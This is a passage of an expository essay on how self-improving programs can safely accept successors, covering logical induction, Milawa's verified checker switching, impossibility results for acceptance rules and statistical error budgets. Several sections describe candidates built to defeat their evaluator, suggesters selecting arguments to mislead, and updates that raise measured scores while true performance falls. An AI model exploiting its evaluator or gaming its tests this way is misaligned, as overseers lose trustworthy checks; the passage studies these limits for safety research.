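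Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would not count as resolved until there was a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction is the computable version. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence A pays one dollar if A is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 per cent. A theorem prover for T runs in the background and proves or disproves more sentences each day.

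The traders in this market are programs that run in polynomial time, which roughly means they are reasonably fast. A sequence of daily prices is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm can produce a logical inductor for any such theorem prover.

Many good properties follow from this condition. Suppose a fast program lists theorems of T whose proofs are very long, and their market prices stay too low. A trader could buy a share in each theorem, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the theorem, and repeat this forever. The prices must therefore approach one dollar long before the proofs arrive.

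The inductor also comes to trust T to some extent. If T is consistent, then for any computable time limit, the inductor comes to assign high probability to the claim that T's theorem prover will not reach a contradiction within that limit. The limit can grow enormously from day to day, but the result doesn't show that the inductor becomes certain that T is consistent.

What matters for self-replacement is whether the inductor trusts its own later prices. It isn't enough that today's price equals the average price it expects in the future. Suppose A has a price of 50 cents today, and the inductor expects a later price of 0 if A is true and one dollar if A is false. The average is 50 cents, as it should be, but the inductor expects its future self to be wrong about A in every case. The self-trust theorem rules this out. In rough terms:

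**If we ask for the probability of A given that the inductor will later consider A more than 95 per cent likely, the answer is at least about 95 per cent.**

This holds even if the inductor currently assigns A a low probability. It is a probabilistic analogue of the reflection principle, with "later assigns a very high probability to" in place of "proves".

The exact version of the theorem is false, again because of a liar sentence. Let A be "the later price of A is below 50 cents". Given that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, the inductor can deduce that A is false. So the theorem requires information about later prices to be slightly blurred. In *Logical Induction* (2016), the full version of the work, the inductor's probability for A is "very low" if the later price is exactly 50 cents, but "roughly 0.5" if it is extremely close to that.

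### Why an inductor cannot yet choose its successor

We could try to build a replacement rule from this theorem. The program would accept Y when the price of "Y is safe" rises above a high threshold, and trust later versions of itself to apply the same rule. There are several obstacles.

The theorem describes what happens in the long run. The word "about" stands for an error that shrinks towards zero as the days pass, but the known bounds on how fast it shrinks are poor. The inductor may be badly wrong about any particular candidate on any particular day. Even a shrinking error can do unlimited damage over a long chain. If the error on day n were 1/n, for example, the errors would add up without limit.

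The later self in the theorem is also the same algorithm, which gets its theorems from the same prover and has run for longer. A program that improves itself may choose a successor with a different algorithm or a stronger T, and the theorem doesn't cover those successors. Demski has tried to close this gap by studying when one inductor should trust another.

Finally, a logical inductor only assigns probabilities. It doesn't choose actions or allocate its computing time among questions, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it uses its resources inefficiently. A designer would still need a decision procedure, and the two-box example shows that reasonable-looking probabilities don't guarantee reasonable choices.

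### Arguments that remain open to revision

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suggest another way a program might trust its own reasoning. They start from the kind of argument mathematicians use when they have no proof. For example, a number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If we know nothing about how the primality of x and of x + 2 are related, we can treat them as independent, which suggests that there are about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N.

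The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs x and x + 1, until somebody points out that one of the two numbers is always even. A heuristic estimator would be a program that takes a claim and a set of such arguments, gives its best estimate, and revises that estimate when given a new argument.

To trust itself, the estimator could follow an additional rule of raising its estimate for X when an argument shows that a convincing argument for X exists, even if it hasn't seen the second argument. Christiano and colleagues think that Löb's theorem probably doesn't apply to this rule. The theorem needs the conditional "if a convincing argument for X exists, then X", which the estimator doesn't have to rate as likely. It treats the existence of the argument as a reason to believe X, which a better argument can still outweigh.

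Such an estimator might even find grounds for believing that its own axioms are consistent. The set theory ZFC has infinitely many axioms, and for each finite selection of them, it can prove that the selection is consistent. It can also prove that it has such a proof for every finite selection. With the additional rule, the estimator could conclude that each selection is almost certainly consistent. Because there are only countably many selections, it could then conclude that all of them are almost certainly consistent, and therefore that ZFC is too. This is the same step from "T proves A(n) for every n" to "for every n, A(n)" that Weaver's machine could not take.

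The idea is much less developed than logical induction. Christiano and colleagues call this part of their paper speculation and advise most readers to skip it. They list six basic properties that an estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but know of no estimator that has all six.

They also expect that a valid argument will sometimes make even a good estimator worse, because someone can select the arguments that point one way. A suggester could do this to get its candidate accepted, like the one that showed only the three surviving fish.

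## Milawa, a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker

Milawa is a working theorem prover built around a proof checker, which it can replace with a more powerful one while running. It makes the swap only after checking a proof that the new checker meets a fixed condition. A suggester can mislead a heuristic estimator by choosing which arguments to present, but it can't mislead a proof checker this way, because a valid proof stays valid whatever the suggester leaves out.

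Jared Davis wrote Milawa for a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. Davis (2009) explains in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* that engineers who verify hardware and software need provers that take large steps, but such provers are complicated and can contain mistakes. Milawa imitates a prover called ACL2, and Davis lists 17 ACL2 releases between 1998 and 2009 that fixed errors in ACL2's reasoning. A checker that accepts only the simplest steps is much easier to get right, but it needs enormous proofs. Milawa starts with a simple checker and uses it to justify better ones.

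### The kernel and its first checker

Milawa's kernel, the part that has to be correct, is 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 lines define the original proof checker, which Davis calls Level 1. It checks proofs in a logic we'll call T, which covers natural numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, and has 56 axioms and 13 inference rules, including a form of induction. Functions in T look like Lisp programs, and the computer can run all but a few special ones.

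The checker treats a proof as a tree of steps. Each step contains the name of a rule, a conclusion, the smaller proofs it relies on and any extra details. For example, one rule allows the step from B to "A or B". The checker confirms that the conclusion has this form, that the smaller proof ends in B, and that A is a grammatical formula. The checker is the relation Prf from Gödel's coding of proofs, written as a program.

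The rest of the kernel carries out four commands, which Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe:

- **verify** checks a proof and records its conclusion as a theorem.
- **def** adds the definition of a recursive function, after checking a proof that the function always terminates.
- **witness** adds a function that picks out an object with a given property, if one exists. T has no symbol for "there is", so it uses these functions instead.
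- **switch** replaces the proof checker.

Every definition becomes an axiom, so without the termination proof a user could define f(x) = f(x) + 1, which would contradict the theorem that no number equals itself plus one.

After a switch, the kernel uses the new checker for every theorem and termination proof. The code that carries out the commands stays the same, so Milawa replaces only part of itself.

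### The fidelity claim

To install a new checker N, the user first defines it as a function in T. The user then proves its fidelity claim, and finally gives the switch command. The fidelity claim is:

**For every x, if N accepts x, then there is a p that the original checker accepts and that has the same conclusion as x.**

If C is the original checker, the formula is roughly

∀x [ N(x) → ∃p ( C(p) ∧ conclusion(p) = conclusion(x) ) ]

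In the full version, both checkers also receive the same lists of axioms, earlier theorems and known functions. The switch command succeeds only if N takes the right inputs and its fidelity claim is already a recorded theorem.

The current checker must accept the proof of the claim before the kernel installs N. If the kernel installed N first and let N check the proof, a checker that accepted everything would pass. Davis compares letting N do this check to asking someone "Do you ever lie?"

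After several switches, the current checker may be Level 5. Level 5 then checks the proof of the claim for Level 6, though that claim still refers to the original checker. If Level 5 is faithful, meaning that everything it accepts has a Level 1 proof, then this claim has one too. If T is also sound, the claim is true, so Level 6 is faithful. The same argument covers every later switch.

This argument requires T to be sound, because a consistent but unsound T might prove the false statement "T proves 0 = 1". Every fidelity claim would then follow in T, even one for a checker that accepts anything.

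### Why Löb's theorem does not block the switch

The kernel could have required a proof that whatever N accepts is true. The table compares that condition with the fidelity claim, where □P means that the original checker accepts some proof of P.

| Condition on N | What T must prove for every P | The same line when N is a copy of the original checker |
|---|---|---|
| What N accepts is true | N accepts a proof of P → P | □P → P |
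| Fidelity claim | N accepts a proof of P → □P | □P → □P |

If the new checker is a copy of the original, the first condition is the reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T can't prove this principle for every P unless T is inconsistent. The fidelity claim for a copy has the same sentence on both sides, so T proves it immediately. The first condition would also rule out any new checker that provably accepts everything the original does, including all of Davis's later checkers.

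Payor made the same change in the chocolate model by requiring T to prove that a proof will exist. The fidelity claim is also close to Dai's subset rule, which lets a successor accept only what the original program would accept.

When N accepts a proof of P, T can establish only that P is provable (□P), but the kernel still records P as a theorem. In *Milawa*, the abstract of a talk on the system, Moore points out that nobody has to generate the Level 1 proof of P, because Davis has proved that it exists.

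Weaver's machine was stuck at this point because it couldn't infer A from the fact that its assistant had proved A. Milawa's kernel can continue because its code includes a rule that allows it to. The rule is justified by an argument from outside T. Someone who accepts that T is sound can argue that if T proves □P, then P has a proof. This argument can't be carried out within T in general, but the kernel only has to follow the rule.

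### Shorter proofs but no new theorems

The drawback of this solution is that no switch can extend what Milawa can prove in principle. Level 1 would accept any theorem that Level 11 accepts, given a long enough proof.

Suppose a user tries to install a checker that accepts one extra axiom, "T is consistent". The new checker accepts a one-line proof of this axiom, so the fidelity claim requires T to prove that T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T would then prove its own inconsistency, which no sound system does. The switch fails, even though anyone who believes T is sound should accept the new axiom.

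Milawa therefore meets the third demand on a replacement protocol, that the chain of successors must not lose strength. Every level can be as strong as T, but no stronger, whereas the programs in the tower lose a level at each replacement.

The user gains shorter proofs, which can make it practical to prove theorems whose Level 1 proofs wouldn't fit in any computer's memory.

The switch command doesn't test whether the new checker is an improvement. A checker that rejects every proof satisfies the fidelity claim, since it never accepts anything that lacks a Level 1 proof. Installing it would be safe but useless, as Davis and Myreen note, because the kernel could then never accept another theorem. A Gödel machine would need a proof that the switch raises its expected utility, but in Milawa the user decides which checkers are worth installing.

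### From Level 1 to Level 11

A simple example shows how a new checker can shorten proofs. Level 1 has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A", so it needs three lines:

1. A or B. This is given.
2. Not-A or A. This is an instance of a basic rule.
3. B or A. This follows by the cut rule, which goes from "A or B" and "not-A or C" to "B or C". Here C is A.

Level 2 accepts the swap as a single step. To justify this, Davis wrote a builder, a function that takes any Level 1 proof of "A or B" and adds the missing lines to make a Level 1 proof of "B or A". Davis then proved that the builder's output is well formed, has the right conclusion and is accepted by the Level 1 checker.

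A builder also lets us assume less about T. The builder always terminates, so a finite calculation would reveal any error in its output. The claim that the output is always correct is therefore a Π₁ sentence, and T only needs to be consistent for its proof of the claim to be reliable.

Level 2 adds 26 rules of this kind. Another regroups "(A or B) or C" as "A or (B or C)", which takes eight steps in Level 1. The Level 1 proof of Level 2's fidelity claim involves 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB. About 80 per cent of the definitions and theorems belong to general libraries rather than to the new rules. Early in the project, Davis seriously doubted that producing such a proof would be practical.

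Each level checks the proof of the next level's fidelity, because a Level 1 proof of the final checker's fidelity would have been far too large. Level 2 accepts shorter proofs than Level 1, which makes it practical to prove the fidelity of Level 3, and so on. For each level, Davis looked for rules that would shorten later proofs the most without being too hard for the current checker to verify.

To compare the levels, Davis and Myreen had Milawa prove the same fact at every level. The fact is about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions, such as working out that the factorial of 5 is 120. The size of a proof is the number of ordered pairs it contains, which are the basic unit of storage in Lisp.

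| Level | What it adds | Proof size (millions of pairs) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the primitive rules | not completed | not completed |
| 2 | basic rules for "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | groundwork for handling lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | records of the assumptions used in rewriting | 1,049 | 3,120 |
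| 6 | the core method for splitting a proof into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | records of the main rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | rewriting with rules that always apply | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | rewriting with rules that have conditions | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | all the remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

The attempt to build a Level 1 proof failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. From Level 2 to Level 11, the proof becomes about 300 times smaller, and the checking time falls from almost nine hours to under three minutes. The checking time rises slightly at Levels 5 and 10, although the proofs get smaller, because a larger step can take longer to check. The size of the improvement also depends on the theorem. For example, better case splitting does little for a proof that is mainly rewriting.

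By Level 11, the checker has become a theorem prover that can apply a series of proof methods as a single step. The prover has about 2,000 functions and 100,000 lines, according to slides by Myreen and Davis (2011). The complete series of replacements involves 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and the proofs take up 8.4 GB.

Davis worked out a plan for these proofs in ACL2, then repeated it with Milawa's own proof methods, which no one had yet verified, and had the program expand the results into steps that the kernel could check. The interface used for this work lets a user skip proofs or add arbitrary axioms. But mistakes in ACL2 or the interface can't lead the kernel to accept a false fidelity claim, because the kernel checks the finished proofs itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents divide the work between a suggester and a verifier in the same way.

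Davis also ran the kernel on four computers with several different Lisp systems to guard against hardware and software faults. Some runs crashed or ran out of memory. The runs that finished took from 19 hours to 13 days, and none rejected a proof.

### Matching the proof to the running code

The fidelity claim is about a function in T, but after a switch the computer runs compiled machine code. Suppose a user could give the name N to a function in T that rejects everything and also to a Lisp program that accepts everything. The user could easily prove the fidelity claim about the function, but the kernel would then run the Lisp program.

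The kernel prevents this by creating both versions from the same definition. When a user defines a function in T, the kernel has the Lisp system compile a program with the same name, inputs and body. Users can't redefine the kernel's own functions. The fidelity claim refers to the original checker by name, so before proving any such claim, the user has to enter the checker's definition in T. The kernel accepts the definition only if it exactly matches the code already running.

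The functions that the witness command creates are an exception. In T, such a function can pick out a proof of P whenever P has one, but this doesn't give the computer a way to find the proof. The Lisp version therefore stops with an error message and can't return an answer that conflicts with T.

All this still depends on the Lisp system compiling and running the programs correctly. John Harrison, who wrote the prover HOL Light, called the step from a function in a logic to a program that appears to match it "a glaring leap of faith". Myreen and Davis quote this remark in *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover* to explain why they built Jitawa, a Lisp system designed to run Milawa.

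Jitawa contains about 8,200 lines of verified machine code, including a compiler and a garbage collector, which recovers memory that a program no longer needs. Jitawa needs the compiler because the code for a new checker doesn't exist until Milawa is running. Ordinary Lisp systems also compile new functions, but their source code is tens of megabytes long, and nobody had verified it.

Jitawa takes five days to work through all the replacements, about eight times as long as Clozure Common Lisp, one of the faster ordinary systems.

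### Proving soundness from a stronger system

The argument that faithful checkers install only faithful checkers assumed that T is sound. T can't prove this about itself, so Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a separate theorem prover with a more powerful logic. They proved three things:

- T is sound.
- The kernel's source code accepts only what T's rules allow.
- Jitawa runs that source code correctly.

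The soundness proof follows the informal argument that every theorem of PA is true. HOL4's logic, unlike T, can define truth for the formulas of T, so the argument can be formalized there. The most interesting case was T's induction rule, which uses infinite ordinals as well as finite ones. The rule is sound because no sequence of these ordinals can decrease forever, which Matt Kaufmann and Konrad Slind had already proved in HOL4.

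Davis and Myreen proved that the kernel's current checker always accepts only formulas that T can prove. This is true of the original checker, and every command keeps it true. The switch command does so because it installs a new checker only if T proves that checker's fidelity claim, and since T is sound, the claim is true.

The result covers every series of switches a user could make, including switches to checkers that nobody has written yet. Milawa couldn't have proved this in T, because the result implies that T never proves 0 = 1.

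Davis and Myreen combined the three results into one theorem about the machine code. When Milawa runs on Jitawa, it either stops with an error message or finishes after reporting only true theorems. A version of Jitawa that always stopped immediately with an error message would also satisfy this theorem. The five-day run shows that the real Jitawa can run Milawa to completion.

The verification found no error that would have let Milawa prove something false, but it uncovered two minor bugs. One was a harmless omission from a table of functions, and the other allowed definitions with badly formed lists of inputs. Both appeared in the main text of Davis's dissertation, and many careful readers had missed them. Davis and Myreen estimate that developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years.

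### What must still be trusted

The sixth demand on a replacement protocol was that the code that runs is the code that the theorem describes. Milawa comes closer to meeting it than the theoretical designs do, but Davis and Myreen list several places where an error could remain:

- HOL4 checked the main theorem. HOL4 itself might contain a mistake, or there might be a fault in its own runtime, its compiler, the operating system or the hardware it ran on.
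- The theorem describes a mathematical model of an x86 processor. The model might be wrong, and a physical chip might not behave as its designers intended.
- Jitawa relies on an operating system to read input, write output and keep other programs out of its memory. A short program that nobody has verified sets aside the memory and starts Jitawa.
- The theorem depends on definitions that people wrote, such as the definition of truth for formulas in T. If one of these is wrong, the theorem doesn't mean what its authors intended.

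Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, considers proving a checker correct below the level of machine code, down to the chip's logic gates or even its manufacturing process. But such a proof would apply only to one chip design or one way of making it. Carneiro chose machine code because a proof at that level applies to any computer with the same instruction set.

Gödel's theorem also limits how far proof can justify trust in HOL4. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) notes that we shouldn't expect to construct a model of HOL, the logic behind HOL4, within HOL itself without adding an axiom. Davis and Myreen report that Harrison proved HOL consistent with the help of an extra axiom, and used ordinary HOL to prove the consistency of a version with one axiom removed. As in the tower, we can use a stronger system to justify trusting a weaker one, but we have to accept the strongest system without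 such a proof.

### Checkers that stay fixed

Fixed checkers, which came up in the dispute over ordinary program verification, are now in regular use. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes several built with CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Two of them, cake_lpr and cake_pb, check results in the annual international competitions for SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false.

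A solver that finds a solution can present it. If the solver reports that there is none, it has to produce a proof, which the CakeML checker verifies. The solver can be any program, and its owner can replace it without proving anything about the new version. However, each answer has to come with its own evidence. Milawa's later checkers avoid this requirement because the fidelity proof covers all their future answers.

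Carneiro's Metamath Zero handles long proofs by checking primitive steps very quickly. It can check a library of more than 34,000 set theory proofs in about a fifth of a second. Carneiro planned to use the system to verify its own checker down to the machine code, and that proof was still under way in 2019.

Users of CakeML's checkers have to trust much the same things as users of Milawa: the definitions of the problems, the model of the computer, and HOL4. The checkers' developers plan to make them faster by verifying new compiler optimizations. People approve each new version with a proof in HOL4, so the new version doesn't have to be faithful to the old one. They could even approve a checker with stronger axioms if HOL4 could prove those axioms sound. For example, HOL4 can prove that T is consistent, so it could justify the extra axiom that Milawa's switch command has to refuse.

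## Acceptance by tests and statistics instead of proof

A new proof checker is an unusual successor because the claim that it accepts only valid proofs is a mathematical statement. For most changes to AI systems, correctness is harder to state mathematically. When a coding agent gets a new editing tool or a neural network gets new weights, the developers usually run tests and keep the change if the score rises. The acceptance rule might be a set of tests, an automated reviewer or a reward model, which is a neural network that scores outputs, but it must eventually return yes or no.

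*The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, examines how good such a rule could be if it had unlimited time and memory.

### A candidate that defeats the rule

Moser and colleagues give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and a score of 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A candidate q is an improvement on the current program p if q has the higher score. Their first theorem is:

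**No acceptance rule that always halts accepts exactly the improvements.**

To prove it, suppose V is such a rule, and let p be a program that outputs 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V on p and on q's own code, then does the opposite of what V's answer implies.

| V's answer about q | Output of q | Score of q | V's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 0 | 0 | q is no better than p |
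| reject | 1 | 1 | q is an improvement |

V is wrong in both cases, so no such rule exists. The program that refuses chocolate only if the rule accepts it works in the same way.

The proof needs V to halt. Without that requirement, V could be a rule that runs the candidate and accepts it if it ever outputs 1. For this p, the rule accepts every improvement and nothing else. When q runs this rule on itself, the rule runs q, which runs the rule again, and neither ever finishes. So q scores 0, and the rule correctly never accepts it, but never rejects it either.

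The proof uses a simple score only for convenience. It works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Such scores include a success rate on a benchmark and an expected reward in a simulated world.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "outputs 1 on the input 0". It shows that no program can always halt and correctly determine whether a given program has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

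For a fixed p, "q is an improvement on p" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also constructs the candidate that defeats the rule, which illustrates the practical danger that a program able to predict its evaluator's answers can exploit them.

The two theorems show that no method can be right about all possible programs, but a rule can still be right about every candidate it is used to judge.

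### What a proof-based rule gives up

Suppose a rule accepts a candidate q only with a proof in T that q is an improvement. If T is sound, the rule can always halt and never accept a bad candidate. The theorem implies that such a rule must reject some good candidates.

Suppose the rule searches through all proofs of up to k symbols. If it found a proof that the q in the table is an improvement, q would output 0 and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the search fails, q outputs 1, and the rule has rejected an improvement. T does have a proof that q outputs 1, which records the whole run, but that proof has more than k symbols.

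Allowing longer proofs doesn't solve the problem. Let p be a program that searches for a contradiction in T and outputs 1 if it finds one. If T is sound, p runs forever and scores 0, so a program that immediately outputs 1 is an improvement. To accept it, the rule needs a proof in T that p never outputs 1, which would also prove that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof, so the rule can never replace p with anything.

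Moser and colleagues show that any rule of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A computer can list all the pairs of programs for which T proves an improvement, but no computer can list all the true improvements. If the rule missed only finitely many, adding them to the first list would produce a complete list, which is impossible. The original Gödel machine has this limitation because it relies on proof.

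### Searching, randomising and hiding the rule

Moser and colleagues prove that a rule also can't search a list of proposals and return one improvement whenever the list contains one. This is impossible even though the rule wouldn't have to judge every candidate, and even if it could read the code of the program that generates the list.

Their generator first proposes a program q that outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of p. If the searcher chooses q, it has chosen a program no better than p. If it chooses anything else or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

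Letting a rule flip coins doesn't help. Suppose the rule halts for every sequence of coin flips and gives the wrong answer about each candidate with probability at most one third. A deterministic program could then work through all the sequences, calculate the probability that the rule accepts, and accept when that probability is at least one half. That program would be a perfect rule, which the first theorem excludes.

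Hiding the rule's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but it still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict a hidden rule's decisions from its past ones. The theorems don't apply to a rule that consults a person, because such a rule isn't a fixed computation. That isn't evidence that the person would judge correctly.

### Tests with a time limit

Real tests have a time limit. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within 1,000 steps, and the rule considers at most ten proposals, each of which the generator must produce within a set time. The rule can run each proposal for 1,000 steps and return the first that scores higher than p. Moser and colleagues show that this rule always halts, returns only programs with a higher measured score than p, and finds such a program if the proposals include one.

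The earlier trick no longer works, because the rule takes more than 1,000 steps. A candidate that ran the rule inside itself would run out of time and score 0.

However, the guarantee now covers the measured score, which can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens with every update. The table shows their construction for ten tasks. A slow answer is correct but arrives after the time limit, so it counts only towards the true score.

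| Program | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another answer wrong. The rule accepts all five updates, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. None of these programs tries to deceive the rule or refers to itself.

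A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a larger budget. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these longer tests. They formalized the theorems on acceptance, search and time limits in Lean 4, but not the results on randomised rules or the chain of updates.

### A certificate based on statistics

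Test scores also vary by chance. If a program tries enough useless changes, some will do well in the tests and the program will adopt them. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Statistical Gödel Machine" that limits the probability of this over the program's whole life.

The machine tests the current program and the candidate on the same tasks, so that an easy or hard task affects both equally. For each task, it records the difference between their results, for example 1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the current program does, and 0 otherwise. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the true average difference. The candidate gets a certificate and replaces the current program only if this bound is above zero.

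One way of calculating the bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent measurements is likely to be from its true value. For differences between −1 and 1, the machine accepts the candidate if

average difference > √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

where δ is the permitted probability of accepting a candidate that isn't an improvement. Wu and colleagues also describe e-values, which let the machine check the evidence repeatedly as it arrives and stop early. An e-value works like the running total of a gambler who keeps betting that the candidate is better. 

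The machine starts these bets with a stake of 1. Its total grows when the candidate does better in a test and shrinks when the candidate does worse. The machine accepts the candidate once the total reaches 1/δ. If the candidate is no better, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ.

### Dividing an error budget

Suppose the machine tests every candidate at δ = 5 per cent, and each useless candidate has the full 5 per cent chance of passing. If the machine independently tests 100 useless candidates, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent.

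The remedy is to set a limit δ on the total probability of false acceptance and give each attempt a share of it. The probability of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate attempts. Wu and colleagues use shares such as δ/[k(k + 1)] for the kth attempt. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n shares add up to δ × n/(n + 1), which is always less than δ.

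The table divides a total budget of 5 per cent in this way. Its last column applies the Hoeffding rule to a candidate whose success rate on the tasks is ten percentage points higher than the current program's.

| Attempt | Share of the budget (per cent) | Total spent so far (per cent) | Paired tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 738 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 958 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 4.55 | 1,540 |
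| 100 | 0.0005 | 4.95 | 2,444 |

The hundredth share is about 5,000 times smaller than the first, but the number of tests little more than triples, because it depends on the logarithm of the share. Smaller gains require many more tests. If the gain were one percentage point instead of ten, every number in the last column would be about 100 times as large.

The machine can save tests and budget by first screening candidates with a few quick tests. Only a candidate that passes goes on to full confirmation and uses up a share of the budget.

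The guarantee holds only if the machine fixes the candidate, the permitted error and the testing procedure before it draws the confirmation tests. A candidate may depend on the results of earlier attempts, but not on the tests that will decide whether it is accepted.

The acceptance rule also stays outside the program it evaluates. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because no candidate has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. But the program can't replace the rule without losing the guarantee.

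### What the experiments found

A statistical guarantee holds only if the program applies the test that the theorem describes. The 2025 version of *SGM* reported accepted improvements in image classification and in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues no longer count LunarLander or one of the image tests as certified, because the lower bounds they had plotted were below zero. Another image test had shown a gain of 5.5 percentage points against a different baseline, but the matched pairs give a gain of only 1.5 points.

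The revision adds a small experiment with a real neural network that classifies photographs into 100 categories. In each round, the system trained three copies of the current network at different learning rates. It picked the copy that did best on one set of images and compared it with the current network on 25,000 random draws from another set.

In the first round, only the candidate was right in 3,941 draws and only the current network in 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the rule accepted the candidate. In the second round, the counts were 401 and 405, and the rule rejected the candidate even though it had looked slightly better in the selection stage. On a third set of images, the rejected network scored 77.39 per cent and the one it would have replaced 77.35 per cent. The rejection therefore didn't prevent any visible harm, only a change made without good evidence.

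In the first of two simulations, a program adjusted how it estimated integrals, and Wu and colleagues ran it 2,000 times under each acceptance rule. With the quick screening alone, 76.5 per cent of runs adopted at least one harmful change. With the error budget, none did, but this took almost nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that tested each candidate at the 5 per cent level, with no total budget, also adopted no harmful changes and took slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget.

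In the second simulation, some candidates improved the program, some made it worse and some had no effect. The budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3 and 4 per cent to 0.2 per cent or less. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. The budget also blocked improvements. When the larger ones were worth 0.10, the program accepted about 0.3 improvements per run with the budget, compared with 1.3 without it.

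These results support using an error budget when a false acceptance would be very harmful or hard to reverse. For harmless changes, the budget's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. Wu and colleagues also point out that accounting for errors can't fix a badly chosen objective. If the tests measure speed, the budget limits the chance of adopting a program that is no faster, but an unsafe program can still pass.

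### Finite risk and unlimited improvement

An error budget keeps the total risk finite, but the program should also be able to go on improving. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, by Arsenios Scrivens, examines when these aims conflict. Let δₙ be the probability that the rule accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and let aₙ be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires that:

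- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, which limits the total risk.
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite, so the rule doesn't eventually stop accepting safe changes.

Suppose the rule uses only a summary of each change, such as a single number, and safe and unsafe changes can have the same summary. If the numbers for the two groups follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, a rule that accepts 1 per cent of unsafe changes can accept at most 9.2 per cent of safe ones. If it accepts only one unsafe change in a million, it can accept about one safe change in 11,500.

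Scrivens proves that in such cases aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. With the bell curves above, we can take β = 2/3. If the permitted risk falls as 1/n², then aₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), so the sum of the aₙ is finite. The same conflict occurs whenever the permitted risk falls as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, provided the two groups overlap enough.

Scrivens acknowledges that the conflict isn't universal. If the risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n (ln n)²), its sum is still finite, and the best possible rule can keep accepting safe changes forever. Scrivens considers the faster schedules the practically relevant ones, but a designer can choose a slower one.

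Even with the best schedule, acceptances become rare. The table shows the largest number of changes that any rule can be expected to accept if every change is safe, the bell curves are the same as before, and the values of δₙ add up to 1.

| Changes proposed | Safe changes accepted, at most |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 |

I think the most important assumption here is that the evidence about each change never improves. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for their machine, which will almost certainly stop accepting candidates at some point if the number of yes-or-no tests per attempt is capped. But in the error-budget table, the number of tests grows slowly from one attempt to the next. If candidates with a true gain of ten percentage points keep arriving, the machine will accept about half of them, however small their shares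 of the budget become. Scrivens's limit no longer applies because longer tests separate the two bell curves.

### A region of changes known to be safe

Scrivens also gives a rule that never accepts an unsafe change. Suppose engineers have verified that a robot's controller keeps it at least a distance m from every obstacle in a list of situations. Suppose they also know a number L such that moving the controller's parameters by a distance d shifts the robot's path by at most L × d. The rule accepts a new controller exactly when its parameters are less than m/L away from the original's. The robot's path then shifts by less than m, so the robot still avoids every obstacle in those situations.

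In a test with a 240-parameter controller, L was 13.75 and the safe distance was 0.0208. All 200 controllers that Scrivens tried within that distance were safe.

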